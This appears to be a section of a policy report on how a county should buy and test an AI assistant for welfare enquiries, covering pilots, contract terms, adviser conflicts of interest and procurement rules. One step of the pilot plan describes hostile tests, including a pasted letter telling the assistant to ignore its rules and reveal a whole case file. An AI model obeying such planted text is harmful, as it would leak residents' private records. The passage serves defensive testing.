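A whistleblower alleges that Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain compliance reports, fabricated evidence of controls and generated fraudulent audit reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this account. According to an article on the allegations, such conduct is probably unusual, though nobody can tell how widespread it is. A buyer is probably more likely to be misled by an honest report with a narrow scope than by a fabricated one, since the vendor decides which of its systems the auditor examines.

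### A pilot on the buyer's own cases

The county knows one thing better than anyone else in the supply chain, which is what a correct answer to a resident looks like. A pilot puts that knowledge to use. It differs from a sales demonstration because the county picks the questions and marks the answers. The office could run one as follows:

1. Collect real cases. Draw 600 questions at random from the whole of last year's enquiries, use 300 and lock the rest away for later. Remove names and case numbers, but keep the spelling mistakes and the questions that ramble. If only 30 of the 300 are in Spanish, add 70 more and score that language separately.
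2. Have staff write the correct answers before anyone sees what the assistant produces. Two caseworkers do this separately for each question. They note what the answer must contain and what would count as a serious error, such as a wrong deadline. If they disagree and a supervisor cannot settle it, leave the question out, because the rule itself is unclear.
3. Keep the questions and the correct answers from the vendor.
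4. Add hard and hostile cases. A hard case might involve three benefits at once, or have no correct answer except "please call the office". In a hostile one, a tester asks when a neighbour's next payment is due, pretends to be a caseworker, or pastes in a letter containing an instruction to ignore the rules and display the whole file. Use a copy of the case system filled with invented households, so that a leak harms nobody. Count these results apart from the ordinary ones.
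5. Score blind. Someone who will not be marking removes the bidders' names and shuffles their answers together with the replies that staff sent to the same residents last year. Two people then mark each answer. Agree on the pass mark before the marking starts.
6. Repeat the test after each update, with questions from the locked half.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget usually cited as M-25-22, directs US federal agencies to use data they have defined themselves for any independent evaluation. The vendor should not have access to this data, which should resemble the data in real use as closely as possible. Agencies must also test products before awarding a contract where practicable, and their contracts must let them evaluate the system regularly afterwards, for example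 every quarter. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then watch closely and, if practicable, ask for enough detail to reproduce the results. A county can adopt the same rules, although the memorandum does not bind it.

The questions are hard to keep secret because the assistant normally runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor never sees the correct answers, but after the pilot its logs contain all 300 questions. It could then fix the assistant's answers to those questions without changing the rest of the product, which is why half of them are locked away. Vought also requires federal contracts to prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, and the county should want the same.

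None of this requires a data scientist, but it does take time. Suppose a caseworker needs six minutes to write a correct answer and two minutes to mark one. Writing two answers to each of 300 questions takes 60 hours. Having two people mark each answer from three bidders and last year's staff takes another 80. The total is 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of one person's work, which is not much for a system that will answer 36,000 questions a year.

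With that effort, the county can reliably distinguish an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong from one that gets one in fifty wrong. It will also find out whether Spanish speakers get worse advice, which it couldn't learn from any certificate. It will learn little about rare harms because, by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 300 questions shows only that the error rate is below about 1%.

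Including last year's replies from staff lets the county compare each system with the present service. A system that makes mistakes may still be an improvement, but even an impressive system may not improve the service enough to be worth its price. The Department of Veterans Affairs acquired a system to search veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. According to GAO, the department retired it in January 2023, before it went into production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GAO also reports that officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in aerial and satellite images, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. The county could likewise pay each of its three bidders a modest fee for a month's trial.

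A vendor can pass a pilot in several ways without offering a safe product. Its engineers can watch the incoming questions and correct bad answers by hand. It can run the pilot on a large, expensive model and move the county to a cheaper one after the contract is signed. It can delay connecting the assistant to the case records, so that the assistant has no private data to leak. The county can guard against some of this by asking the vendor to confirm in writing that the pilot uses the same release, settings and connections as the product on offer, and that nobody will change them during the trial.

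The hostile cases are the weakest part of the exercise. If a caseworker with no training in computer security talks the assistant into showing an invented household's file, the county can reject the product. If all the caseworkers fail, the county knows only that the filter can stop amateurs. Blind scoring is also imperfect, because people can often recognise AI-written text. It works better for comparing bidders with each other than for comparing the assistant with staff.

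### Contract terms

A pilot measures the assistant as it was in one month, and whether the county can measure it again depends on the contract. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran into this problem when it acquired a generative AI tool to help local communities write hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce the damage from future disasters. Officials told GAO that they used an existing contract because they would have missed important deadlines if they had awarded a new one. This limited the terms they could include, so they could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award to improve the planning features.

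In February 2026, officials reported that FEMA had retired the tool. GAO does not give the reason, so the retirement may be unrelated to the missing term. FEMA had a similar problem with its model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images. It had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, and later could not share the model's output with state and federal partners. Once a contract is signed, the vendor has little reason to grant such rights for free.

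The table lists the terms that would help the county most, and ways a vendor could honour each one and still leave the county at risk.

| Term | What the county would ask for | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Named version | The vendor's release number and the exact version of the developer's model | The vendor rewrites its instructions or filter and keeps the release number |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' warning, with access to the old and new versions side by side | The vendor classes a change as minor |
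| Testing after award | The right to run the county's own questions at any time, and to switch the assistant off if it fails | The vendor has tuned the product to questions in its logs |
| Audit rights | Access to test records, logs and supplier contracts for the county or a firm it appoints | The developer never agreed to open its own records |
| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours of any suspected leak | The vendor does not look for leaks |
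| Warranty | The safety claim itself, with its rate and conditions, and a remedy if it proves false | The vendor limits its liability to a small sum, or goes out of business |
| Exit | Export of the county's data in a usable format, then deletion | Nobody can inspect the backups |

The county's lawyer can borrow much of the wording from a General Services Administration (GSA) clause for its purchases of products built on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), vendors must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model. If a developer decides to retire a model, the vendor must give notice within five business days of learning of the decision. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for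 new contracts* adds that vendors have seven days to report a material change that substantially weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the system at any time.

Under the clause, the vendor remains responsible even when another company controls the underlying model, so it must get matching promises from the developer or carry the risk itself. Mondaq's guide to the clause, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), explains that it also overrides the vendor's own commercial terms. Vendors usually write those terms in their own favour. A county has less bargaining power than the federal government, and some vendors will refuse such a clause.

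An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was more useful to buyers in one respect, because it would have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new models side by side before a switch, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The government would not have had to show vendors its test data. At the pace assumed above, the county would need about 80 hours to write answers to 300 fresh questions and mark the new version's replies. Two caseworkers could finish that in a week, so 30 days of overlap would let the county test the new version before residents depended on it. If the new version did worse, the county would want to stay on the old one. Vought encourages federal agencies to require vendors either to meet performance standards before they deploy a new version or to return to the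 previous one if the new one falls short.

Notice periods do not help with AI that the buyer never set out to buy. The final GSA clause does not apply where the language model is only incidental to a commercial product. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products, such as word processors, in which AI is a minor part. AI features that vendors switch on in software their customers already have may therefore fall outside both. The county could add a sentence to each of its software contracts requiring that any new AI feature stay off until the county turns it on.

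Buyers should check when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. Legal 500 notes that the 72 hours run from the discovery of an incident, or from actual knowledge of a material violation. A vendor that never searches its logs for leaked data will discover no leaks and have none to report. The county needs a second term requiring the vendor to look for leaks, for example by checking a random sample of answers every month for details of people other than the resident who asked.

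A warranty gives the vendor its own reason to make the safety claim true. The GSA clause is weak here because it requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, which a vendor can make and still supply an assistant that is often wrong. The county could ask for a promise that it can test itself, such as "In a random sample of 400 answers that caseworkers mark each quarter, no more than 2% will misstate a benefit rule. If more do, the county pays half the fee for that quarter." A reduced fee is easier to collect than damages, since the county keeps the money. The county can also make the vendor's answers to its written questions part of the warranty, which gives the vendor a reason to answer carefully.

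The bidders' reactions are also informative, because a vendor must have measured its error rate to know what a 2% limit would cost it. Without that measurement, signing is a gamble. Reluctance to sign is only a hint, however, because a small company with a good product may be unable to afford the risk.

Exit terms affect how well the county can enforce the other terms, because a threat to leave means little if the county cannot move its data. Under the GSA clause, vendors must support export in open or standard formats, and must delete government data and document the deletion when the contract ends. FedScoop reports that if the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor is liable for the costs of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the order's value, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order.

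GSA's contracting officers may now add the clause to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause would have only partly helped FEMA. FEMA bought its planning tool through GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA is due to add the clause to those contracts through mass modifications. But the clause gives the government a right to run its own tests, whereas FEMA wanted the vendor to do the testing. An agency without technical experts may not be able to use that right.

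### What remains unchecked

The county can see little of the developer's model. The GSA clause requires a system that works through intermediate steps, such as looking up documents, to provide a summary of the steps it records, but MeriTalk points out that the summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. If the assistant turned away a resident who qualified, the county might learn from the summary that the assistant had looked up the correct rule, but not why the answer was wrong or how many other residents had received the same one. The developer may know of a fault that explains the error, but the vendor's promises do not oblige the developer to tell the county. Outside audits of developers could provide some of this information, but the county cannot order one.

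The county also has to take deletion on trust. When the contract ends, it will receive a document stating that the vendor has erased the residents' questions. To confirm this, someone would have to examine backups and logs at the vendor, the developer and the cloud company.

The strength of the filter also remains unknown. Several decisions that look administrative require technical judgment, such as whether a change the vendor calls minor could affect eligibility answers, whether it matters that a SOC 2 report excludes the developer, and whether 2% is a demanding limit or one that any product on the market would meet.

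## What makes an adviser free of conflicts of interest

The county could pay someone to make those judgments, such as a consultancy with an AI practice, a computer science professor, a small testing firm or an engineer who used to work for a developer. Any of them could probably say whether a 2% error limit is demanding. How far the county should rely on the answer depends partly on what the adviser stands to gain from it.

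All four might call themselves independent, but an adviser without one conflict of interest can still have another. For example, a professor with nothing to sell may run all her experiments on computing time donated by a developer. The county will learn more by asking about each possible conflict separately.

### Five tests of independence

| Test | What the county would ask | An answer that should worry it |
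|---|---|---|
| What the adviser sells | Does any company in your group sell, resell or install AI systems? | A sister company resells one developer's model |
| Who pays | Who else has given you money, or anything worth money, in the past three years? | A vendor pays a fee for each customer the adviser refers |
| What later work it hopes for | Will you bid to install, run or test whatever we buy? | "We would expect to support the rollout" |
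| Whom it needs for access | Which company could stop your work by withdrawing something? | It tests models through an account that the developer can close |
| Where its staff come from and go | Who will do the work, where were they before, and do they hold shares? | The lead engineer still owns stock in the developer |

The hope of later work is an easily overlooked conflict of interest because the work hasn't happened yet, but it can involve the most money. According to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, the research group Source Global expects clients to spend $140 billion in 2026 on advice about new technology, including AI, and $236 billion on implementation. A firm that sells both has a reason to recommend projects that need a lot of implementation. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb has pressed consulting firms to change the teams on its account,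 because partners typically have incentives to sell a client more every year at higher prices. It was also trying to cut its consulting bill, so it had its own reasons to complain.

An adviser can depend on a developer for access even when no money is involved. A testing firm may rely on a developer for early use of new models and for engineers who answer its questions, and this dependence would not show in the firm's accounts. If the firm publishes a harsh finding, the developer can become slow to reply.

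Few people with useful knowledge would pass all five tests, since most learned it at a vendor, a developer or a firm that works with one. The county should therefore ask whether an adviser's tie is relevant to the particular question. A professor whose laboratory depends on one developer can still say how many Spanish questions the pilot needs, but she is a poor choice to judge whether that developer's new model is safe enough to replace the old one.

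### Three kinds of conflict in US purchasing law

US federal purchasing law calls this kind of tie an organisational conflict of interest, meaning a business interest that could bias an organisation's advice or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that case law has sorted these conflicts into three categories. In January 2025 the Department of Defense, GSA and NASA proposed adding definitions of all three to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), includes examples that are easy to apply to AI.

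Biased ground rules arise when a company influences the requirements or scoring criteria for a contract that it might win. Suppose a consultancy drafts the county's specification and awards 20 of 100 points for staff certified by a particular developer. The consultancy has 400 such staff and plans to bid. The proposed definition applies whether or not the company skewed the competition on purpose. For example, an engineer who has built a dozen systems on one model may honestly describe the county's needs in terms of what that model does well.

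A company has impaired objectivity when its other interests give it a reason to be less than impartial. The county might ask the integrator to mark 400 answers each quarter and report whether more than 2% misstate a benefit rule. If the integrator's connection to the case records is causing the errors, the integrator would be reporting on its own work. The proposal also treats evaluating a competitor's product as a likely conflict, because the evaluator would gain from a bad result.

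Unequal access to information means that the government has given one bidder useful information that the others cannot get. A firm that helps the county run its pilot will see the locked questions, the correct answers and every bidder's price. A sister company bidding for the next contract could use that information to tune its product to the questions and set its price just below the others. Information from a company's own market research does not count, and neither does the skill an existing supplier has gained by doing the work, which the proposal calls a natural advantage.

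Under the proposal, the agency can structure the work to avoid a conflict, for example by writing tasks that need no subjective judgment or by taking advice from more than one contractor. It can let a company do the present job but exclude it from certain future contracts. This power is the legal basis for barring a company from supplying what it has specified. The agency can also require a mitigation plan, often with a firewall, meaning separate staff, offices, computer access and pay. If impaired objectivity is the only problem, the agency may decide that the risk is acceptable. An official needs hard facts, not just innuendo, to disqualify a bidder.

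A firewall can keep the bidders' prices away from a sister company's sales team. It does less to prevent impaired objectivity, because the advisers still know that their employer sells AI systems.

These definitions are not yet binding. The government began rewriting the whole FAR in 2025, and Fox Rothschild reports that the new text on business ethics left the proposal out, with a policy to follow later. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Koses, 2025) told GSA's staff that the older, vaguer rules on organisational conflicts remain, with plain-language edits. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that virtually all federal agencies had provisionally adopted the rewritten text and that formal rulemaking had begun. The first batch of formal rules did not include the part on organisational conflicts.

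Even if adopted as written, the definitions would not bind a county or apply to federal contracts for commercial products. But the county can copy them at no cost into its contract with an adviser, and can require the adviser to disclose any conflict that arises during the work.

### Federally funded research and development centers

The federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is the most complete legal form of the disinterested adviser. It is an organisation sponsored by a US agency but run from outside the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) traces the idea to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists to work on radar and the atomic bomb. Civil service rules on pay and hiring made it hard to recruit them directly, but those rules did not apply to contractors.

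Commercial ties were an early concern. RAND, usually counted as the first FFRDC, began in 1946 as an Air Force project inside Douglas Aircraft, which also sold planes to the Air Force. It became a separate non-profit in 1948. MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* describes two aims behind the model: quick access to specialised staff, and advice from people outside the ordinary market. The number of centres peaked at 74 in 1969 and had fallen to 42 by 2021. Of those 42, 27 were laboratories, ten did studies and analysis, and five did systems engineering. The systems engineering centres are the closest to what a buyer of AI needs, because they help agencies write technical requirements and test what contractors deliver.

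Part 35 of the *FAR Overhaul* contains the current rules for federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). An FFRDC gets special access to government and supplier data, including commercial secrets. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, have no organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not compete with other companies for federal contracts, except for the contract to run an FFRDC.

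Barring advisers from competing with vendors removes the advisers' temptation to steer an agency towards their own products. It also makes vendors more willing to share their records. British vendors told regulators they feared that a well-informed buyer could rebuild their product, and they have less reason to fear this from an adviser that cannot sell a rival product.

The bar does not apply to an FFRDC's parent organisation, so an industrial company may run a centre as a separate unit while its other units sell to the government. According to MITRE, the Department of Defense closes this gap by letting only non-profits run its centres.

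A sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre, whether other sources could do the work, how efficient the centre is, and whether it has stayed objective and kept its technical knowledge up to date. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew. Before setting up a new centre, an agency must also ensure that the government has enough expertise to judge the centre's work objectively. A buyer like the county, which wants an adviser because it lacks that expertise, could not meet this condition.

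MITRE, a non-profit company, runs six of the 42 centres. MITRE (2025) lists their main sponsors as the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Treasury with the Internal Revenue Service, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These agencies committed about $441 million in research and development funds to MITRE's centres in the 2019 financial year, based on the sum of the Congressional Research Service's figures for each centre. MITRE says that its lack of commercial conflicts makes trust and objectivity central to its work. The claim is plausible for products, because its centres may not manufacture any or compete with the companies that do. But MITRE still has an interest in keeping its sponsors, and it has run the aviation centre since 1990.

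Congress has criticised FFRDCs for decades. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee complained that a patchwork of weak cost and accounting controls had contributed to the waste of millions of dollars. Later critics objected that centres drift into work outside their mission, and that many operators never have to compete for their contracts. Battelle, for example, has run the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. In the defence budget law for 2016, Congress ordered a review of whether technical advisers to defence programmes, including FFRDCs, gain unfair advantages. Congress also limits how many staff-years the Department of Defense may buy from its centres. Department officials told GAO that demand far exceeds this limit, so some work has to wait for later years.

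The Professional Services Council, the trade association for companies that would like the work, made the same case in 2012, arguing that private firms could do systems engineering as well as the FFRDCs and without conflicts. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Defense Department, agreed in 2016 that for-profit firms could now provide most of these technical services. It still saw sound reasons to use FFRDCs in many cases, including to avoid conflicts of interest and to handle competitors' confidential information.

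Most of these criticisms concern cost, scope and the lack of competition, and the worst incidents happened at nuclear laboratories, whose main work is research. They do not show that FFRDCs give slanted advice. In 2019 GAO found that all five of the defence department's study and analysis centres had conflict-of-interest policies that followed the rules, though a policy is weaker evidence than a record of unbiased advice.

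A county could in principle use one of these centres, because a sponsoring agreement may allow work for state and local governments. The sponsor would have to permit the work, and the centre would need time for it.

### What a biased adviser can still tell the buyer

An adviser's conflict of interest matters even if the adviser only gives an opinion and the county makes the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) presents a model in which bias removes information from the advice before it reaches the person who decides. The county therefore cannot solve the problem by allowing for the adviser's interests.

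Suppose the county must decide how elaborate a system to buy, on a scale from 0 (a searchable page of benefit rules) to 1 (the most capable assistant on the market). Its true need is *t*, which is equally likely to be any number on the scale. Only the adviser knows *t*. After hearing the advice, the county buys a system of level *y*. The county's loss is (*y* − *t*)², so it wants *y* to equal *t*. The adviser hopes to install the system and would like one a little more elaborate than the county needs, so the adviser's loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². The number *b* is the adviser's bias, and both sides know it.

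Suppose the adviser's bias, *b*, is 0.1. If the county believed whatever number it heard, an adviser who knew that the right level was 0.4 would say 0.5. If the county subtracted 0.1 from every answer, the adviser would say 0.6 instead. The county can't trust any exact number, however it corrects for the bias.

The adviser can still be honest if it reports only broad categories. Suppose it says only "modest" or "ambitious", and the county takes "modest" to mean a need below 0.3. The county then buys at 0.15, the middle of that range, if it hears "modest", and at 0.65, the middle of the remaining range, if it hears "ambitious". An adviser who sees a need of exactly 0.3 would like the county to buy at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "modest" for any lower need and "ambitious" for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

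The same reasoning limits the number of categories. For the adviser to be indifferent at each boundary, every category must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has width *w*, then *N* categories have widths *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *w* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. The last column of the table shows how much the best available advice reduces the county's average loss, compared with always buying at 0.5 without advice.

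| Adviser's bias *b* | Most messages that can carry information | Reduction in the county's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the county nothing | 0% |

An adviser with a small bias is still worth hearing, but a large bias makes the advice useless, however much the adviser knows. The categories are also narrower at the end of the scale that the adviser dislikes. With a bias of 0.1, "modest" covers less than a third of the scale and "ambitious" covers the rest. A consultancy that recommends the cheap option, against its own interest, therefore gives the county more information than one that recommends the expensive option.

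The county loses more here by keeping the decision than by handing it to the adviser. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.031 if it decides after hearing the adviser. If it let the adviser choose, every purchase would be 0.1 too elaborate and the loss would be 0.01, about a third as much. Wouter Dessein worked out this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The comparison is a poor reason for a public body to give up its decisions, because a real buyer does not know how biased its adviser is and has to answer for the result. But it does mean a buyer cannot treat its right to decide as a substitute for an impartial adviser.

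The model also assumes that the adviser can say anything without penalty and that the county can never check it. Real advisers can provide evidence. If the adviser must hand over 200 marked answers from a simple system and 200 from an elaborate one, any caseworker can compare them, and the county can learn more than the formula allows. Advisers also have reputations to protect. Bias is most dangerous on questions where the county must take the adviser's word, such as how hard the filter is to defeat.

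### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have an annual audit by an outside firm. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's regulator.

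The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, and the others continued as before. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no auditor could win business by being lenient. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements. Engineers from technical colleges visited some of the plants soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these repeat measurements earned more.

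The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied, which suggests that the terms mattered more than the honesty of particular firms. The plants in the new system also cut their pollution.

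The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A county that copied only the central pool should not expect the full effect.

The closest parallel in AI is a test report that a vendor commissions and pays for. A testing firm that wants more work from the vendor has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. A firm that audits a developer at the developer's expense might have that reason too. The county's own adviser is in a better position because the vendor neither chooses nor pays it.

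Some features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce for AI systems. An engineer can conclusively check a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but no standard instrument measures whether an assistant is safe. Random assignment needs many auditors who can all do the same job. The regulator could also require factories to accept their assigned auditor, while a county cannot require this of a developer.

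Back-checks would carry over well to advice on AI systems. After an adviser has marked 300 pilot answers, a second person could mark 60 of them again without seeing the first marks, which would take two hours at two minutes each. The adviser should know in advance that 60 answers will be marked again, but not which ones. Counties could also pay jointly into a fund that assigns advisers by lot. Advisers would then not depend on pleasing one county and could not win work through a vendor's recommendation.

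### Consultancies allied with developers

Many buyers would turn to a large consultancy, but since late 2025 the largest have formed close partnerships with AI developers. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) and Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier.

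OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) announced multi-year partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. The four firms help customers adopt Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and running AI agents. Each firm is setting up dedicated teams with OpenAI certification, and OpenAI provides technical resources, insight into its future plans, and access to its product and research staff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, describes the consultancies as helping to sell the platform as well as install it. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's chief revenue officer said the company had turned to consultancies because of their deep relationships with the businesses it needs to reach. Those relationships rest partly on clients' trust in the firms' advice.

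Some consultancies' ties to AI vendors now include ownership. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a majority-owned subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to build AI systems inside customers' organisations (OpenAI, 2026). Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company are among the investors. Bain & Company (2026) announced that its private equity clients and the companies they own would have priority access to joint work with the subsidiary. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI had promised outside investors a return of at least 17.5% and capped their profit. These terms would make an investor's gain depend less on any single sale, but the consultancies would still earn fees from the work itself.

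Anthropic has built a wider network through a partner programme it launched in March 2026, with $100 million for training, technical support and shared marketing. By June, more than 40,000 firms had applied to join, and more than 10,000 consultants had earned a certificate in Claude. Deloitte was making Claude available to 470,000 people. At that scale, a buyer may struggle to find a large consultancy without such a tie.

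Consultancies learn from working with many vendors, which is a serious argument in their favour. A firm that has connected one developer's model to an old records system at one client, and a rival's model at another, knows which model caused trouble, which a professor without clients would not. Access to developers' plans could also help a client avoid building on a model that is about to be retired, if the firm is free to pass the information on. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four Frontier partners already had deals with OpenAI's rivals, such as Anthropic and Mistral. A firm with several partners has less reason to favour one of them.

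A consultancy with several partners still shares their interest in the client buying an AI system, preferably a large one. If the county would be better off with a searchable web page and one more person to answer the phone, or with a small vendor that runs no partner programme, neither the consultancy nor any of its partners would earn much from saying so. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a second alliance may reduce the consultancy's bias towards a particular developer but not its bias towards a bigger project.

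The announcements are evidence of what the firms stand to gain, but they don't suggest that any firm has misled a client. The county could still consult one of these firms, using the five tests to decide which questions to ask it. A consultancy that will not bid for the installation could explain how to connect an assistant to the case records, since a bad answer would soon become obvious. Its ties matter more if the county asks whether to buy an assistant at all, or which developer's model is safer.

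### Three hard cases

Suppose a small testing firm offers to compare the bidders' products, and the developer of one of the underlying models has given it $20,000 in free credits. The firm has no product and does not hope to install anything, but it might still test that developer's model more thoroughly and learn its quirks, or hesitate to publish something that could end the credits. The county can remove most of this problem by paying for the usage itself. At five cents an answer, 3,000 answers cost $150. A firm that needs far more computing than this could accept credits from every developer on the same terms, disclose the amounts, and refuse any condition that lets a developer see or delay its findings. If only one developer offers credits, the firm should not rank that developer's model against the others.

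A former employee of a developer is a harder choice, because the work that tied her to the company also gave her the experience that makes her worth hiring. She may know which of the developer's tests are demanding and which are for show. If she owns shares in the company, she has a direct interest in its success, and the county should ask her to sell them or stay out of any decision that affects the company. The county should also ask whether she has signed an agreement that stops her from criticising her former employer or revealing what she knows, since an adviser who must leave out bad news is of little use. If she left after a quarrel, she could instead be biased against the company.

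Even after selling her shares, an engineer who hopes to return to a developer next year has a reason to please it now. The January 2025 proposal covers cases where a supplier hires a former official who helped to develop the requirement for its product. The county could ask its adviser not to work for any of the bidders, or for the developers behind them, for a year after the contract award. She will probably charge more, and some good candidates will refuse. A second adviser with a different background could check the few judgments that matter most.

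An FFRDC that depends on one sponsor passes the tests that concern vendors, but its dependence on that sponsor is a weakness. The 1967 criteria required a centre to receive at least 70% of its funding from one agency, so the dependence was deliberate. Suppose the head of the agency has publicly promised an AI system by the summer, and the centre's engineers find that it is not ready. The agency head will also decide whether to renew the centre's agreement, so the centre may be reluctant to recommend buying nothing, even though it has no reason to prefer one vendor to another.

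The required review before renewal only partly addresses this, because the agency reviews its own adviser. The Defense Business Board recommended that independent experts also examine each of the defence department's centres every seven to ten years, including the quality of its work. The county's adviser will face the same pressure on a smaller scale, because the office that hires it may already have told the county board to expect the assistant. The office could ask the adviser to send its report to the board and the procurement officer at the same time, and agree before the work starts to pay the same fee even if the adviser recommends against buying.

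## Writing the specification without making the decision

Once the county has found an adviser whose ties it can accept, it has to decide how much of the purchase to hand over to her. Usually, she writes the specification, the document that states what the assistant must do, within what limits, and how the county will test it. She also does some of the testing. She knows more about AI than anyone in the welfare office, but she usually doesn't score the bids, and an official who answers for the result keeps the decision authority, which is the formal power to approve the specification, choose the supplier and accept the system.

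Suppose that official is the county's welfare director. He and the adviser would divide the work like this:

| Stage | The adviser | The director |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drafts requirements and tests, and explains what each would cost | Changes what he disagrees with and approves the rest |
| Bids | Tests the products and reports the results | Chooses the supplier |
| Delivery | Repeats the tests on the installed system | Accepts or rejects it |
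| Use | Checks samples and advises on updates | Suspends the system, restarts it or ends the contract |

Once the director has accepted the system, the county normally owes the price and can no longer simply send it back.

### Functions that US rules reserve to officials

Federal agencies have to divide the work roughly this way. Only officials, not contractors, may perform "inherently governmental functions". Under Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul*, these include determining what to buy, approving the documents that define requirements and scoring criteria, awarding the contract, ordering changes to it, accepting or rejecting what the contractor delivers, and terminating the contract.

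Under a second list, contractors may generally support the planning of a purchase, help draft the statement of work, assist in the technical evaluation of bids, and evaluate another contractor's performance. Any of these tasks can still become work that contractors may not do, depending on how the agency and the contractor handle it. The distinctions are sometimes very fine. A contractor may vote on a "source evaluation board" but not on a "source selection board", so an outside adviser can help set the scores on which officials base their choice.

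Before an agency invites outside advisers to bid for the work of evaluating proposals, it must also determine that neither it nor another federal agency has enough trained people to do it.

### The bar on supplying what one has specified

A company that drafts a specification could still profit from it by winning the contract. Federal rules have long restricted this, and the official text as of March 2026, *9.505-2 Preparing specifications or work statements*, contains two versions of the restriction.

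One rule applies to a company that writes complete specifications for products that need no further development. The company may not supply those products, even as a subcontractor, for a reasonable period that lasts at least as long as the first production contract. The other rule applies to work statements for systems and services, and covers more companies. A company may not supply the system, its major components or the services even if it only helped with the work statement, or provided material that led to it "directly, predictably, and without delay". Under this rule, if a developer's engineers had helped write the county's work statement, the county probably could not buy a product that ran on that developer's model.

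The bar on work statements has three exceptions. A company may still supply the system if it is the only source, if it took part in the design and development, or if more than one contractor worked on the statement. The exception for design work is a practical one, because agencies want the most advanced firms to develop new systems, and those firms inevitably gain a head start. The exception for several contractors is harder to defend, because two consultancies may share a bias instead of correcting each other's, for example if both have an alliance with the same developer. An agency head can also waive the bar if a written request sets out the extent of the conflict.

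The bar applies only to the contractor that drafted the specification. A consultancy that sells no AI but earns money from a partnership with a developer could write the specification, and a product built on that developer's model could then win the contract. The county can find such ties only by asking about them, as it did when it tested the adviser's independence.

The current rewrite of federal purchasing rules has left the reserved functions and the bar largely unchanged. The government issued model text for Part 9, which contains the conflict rules, on 21 August 2025 and for Part 7 on 4 September, according to the *FAR Overhaul* website. Koses applied the new Part 9 to GSA's purchases from 3 November 2025.

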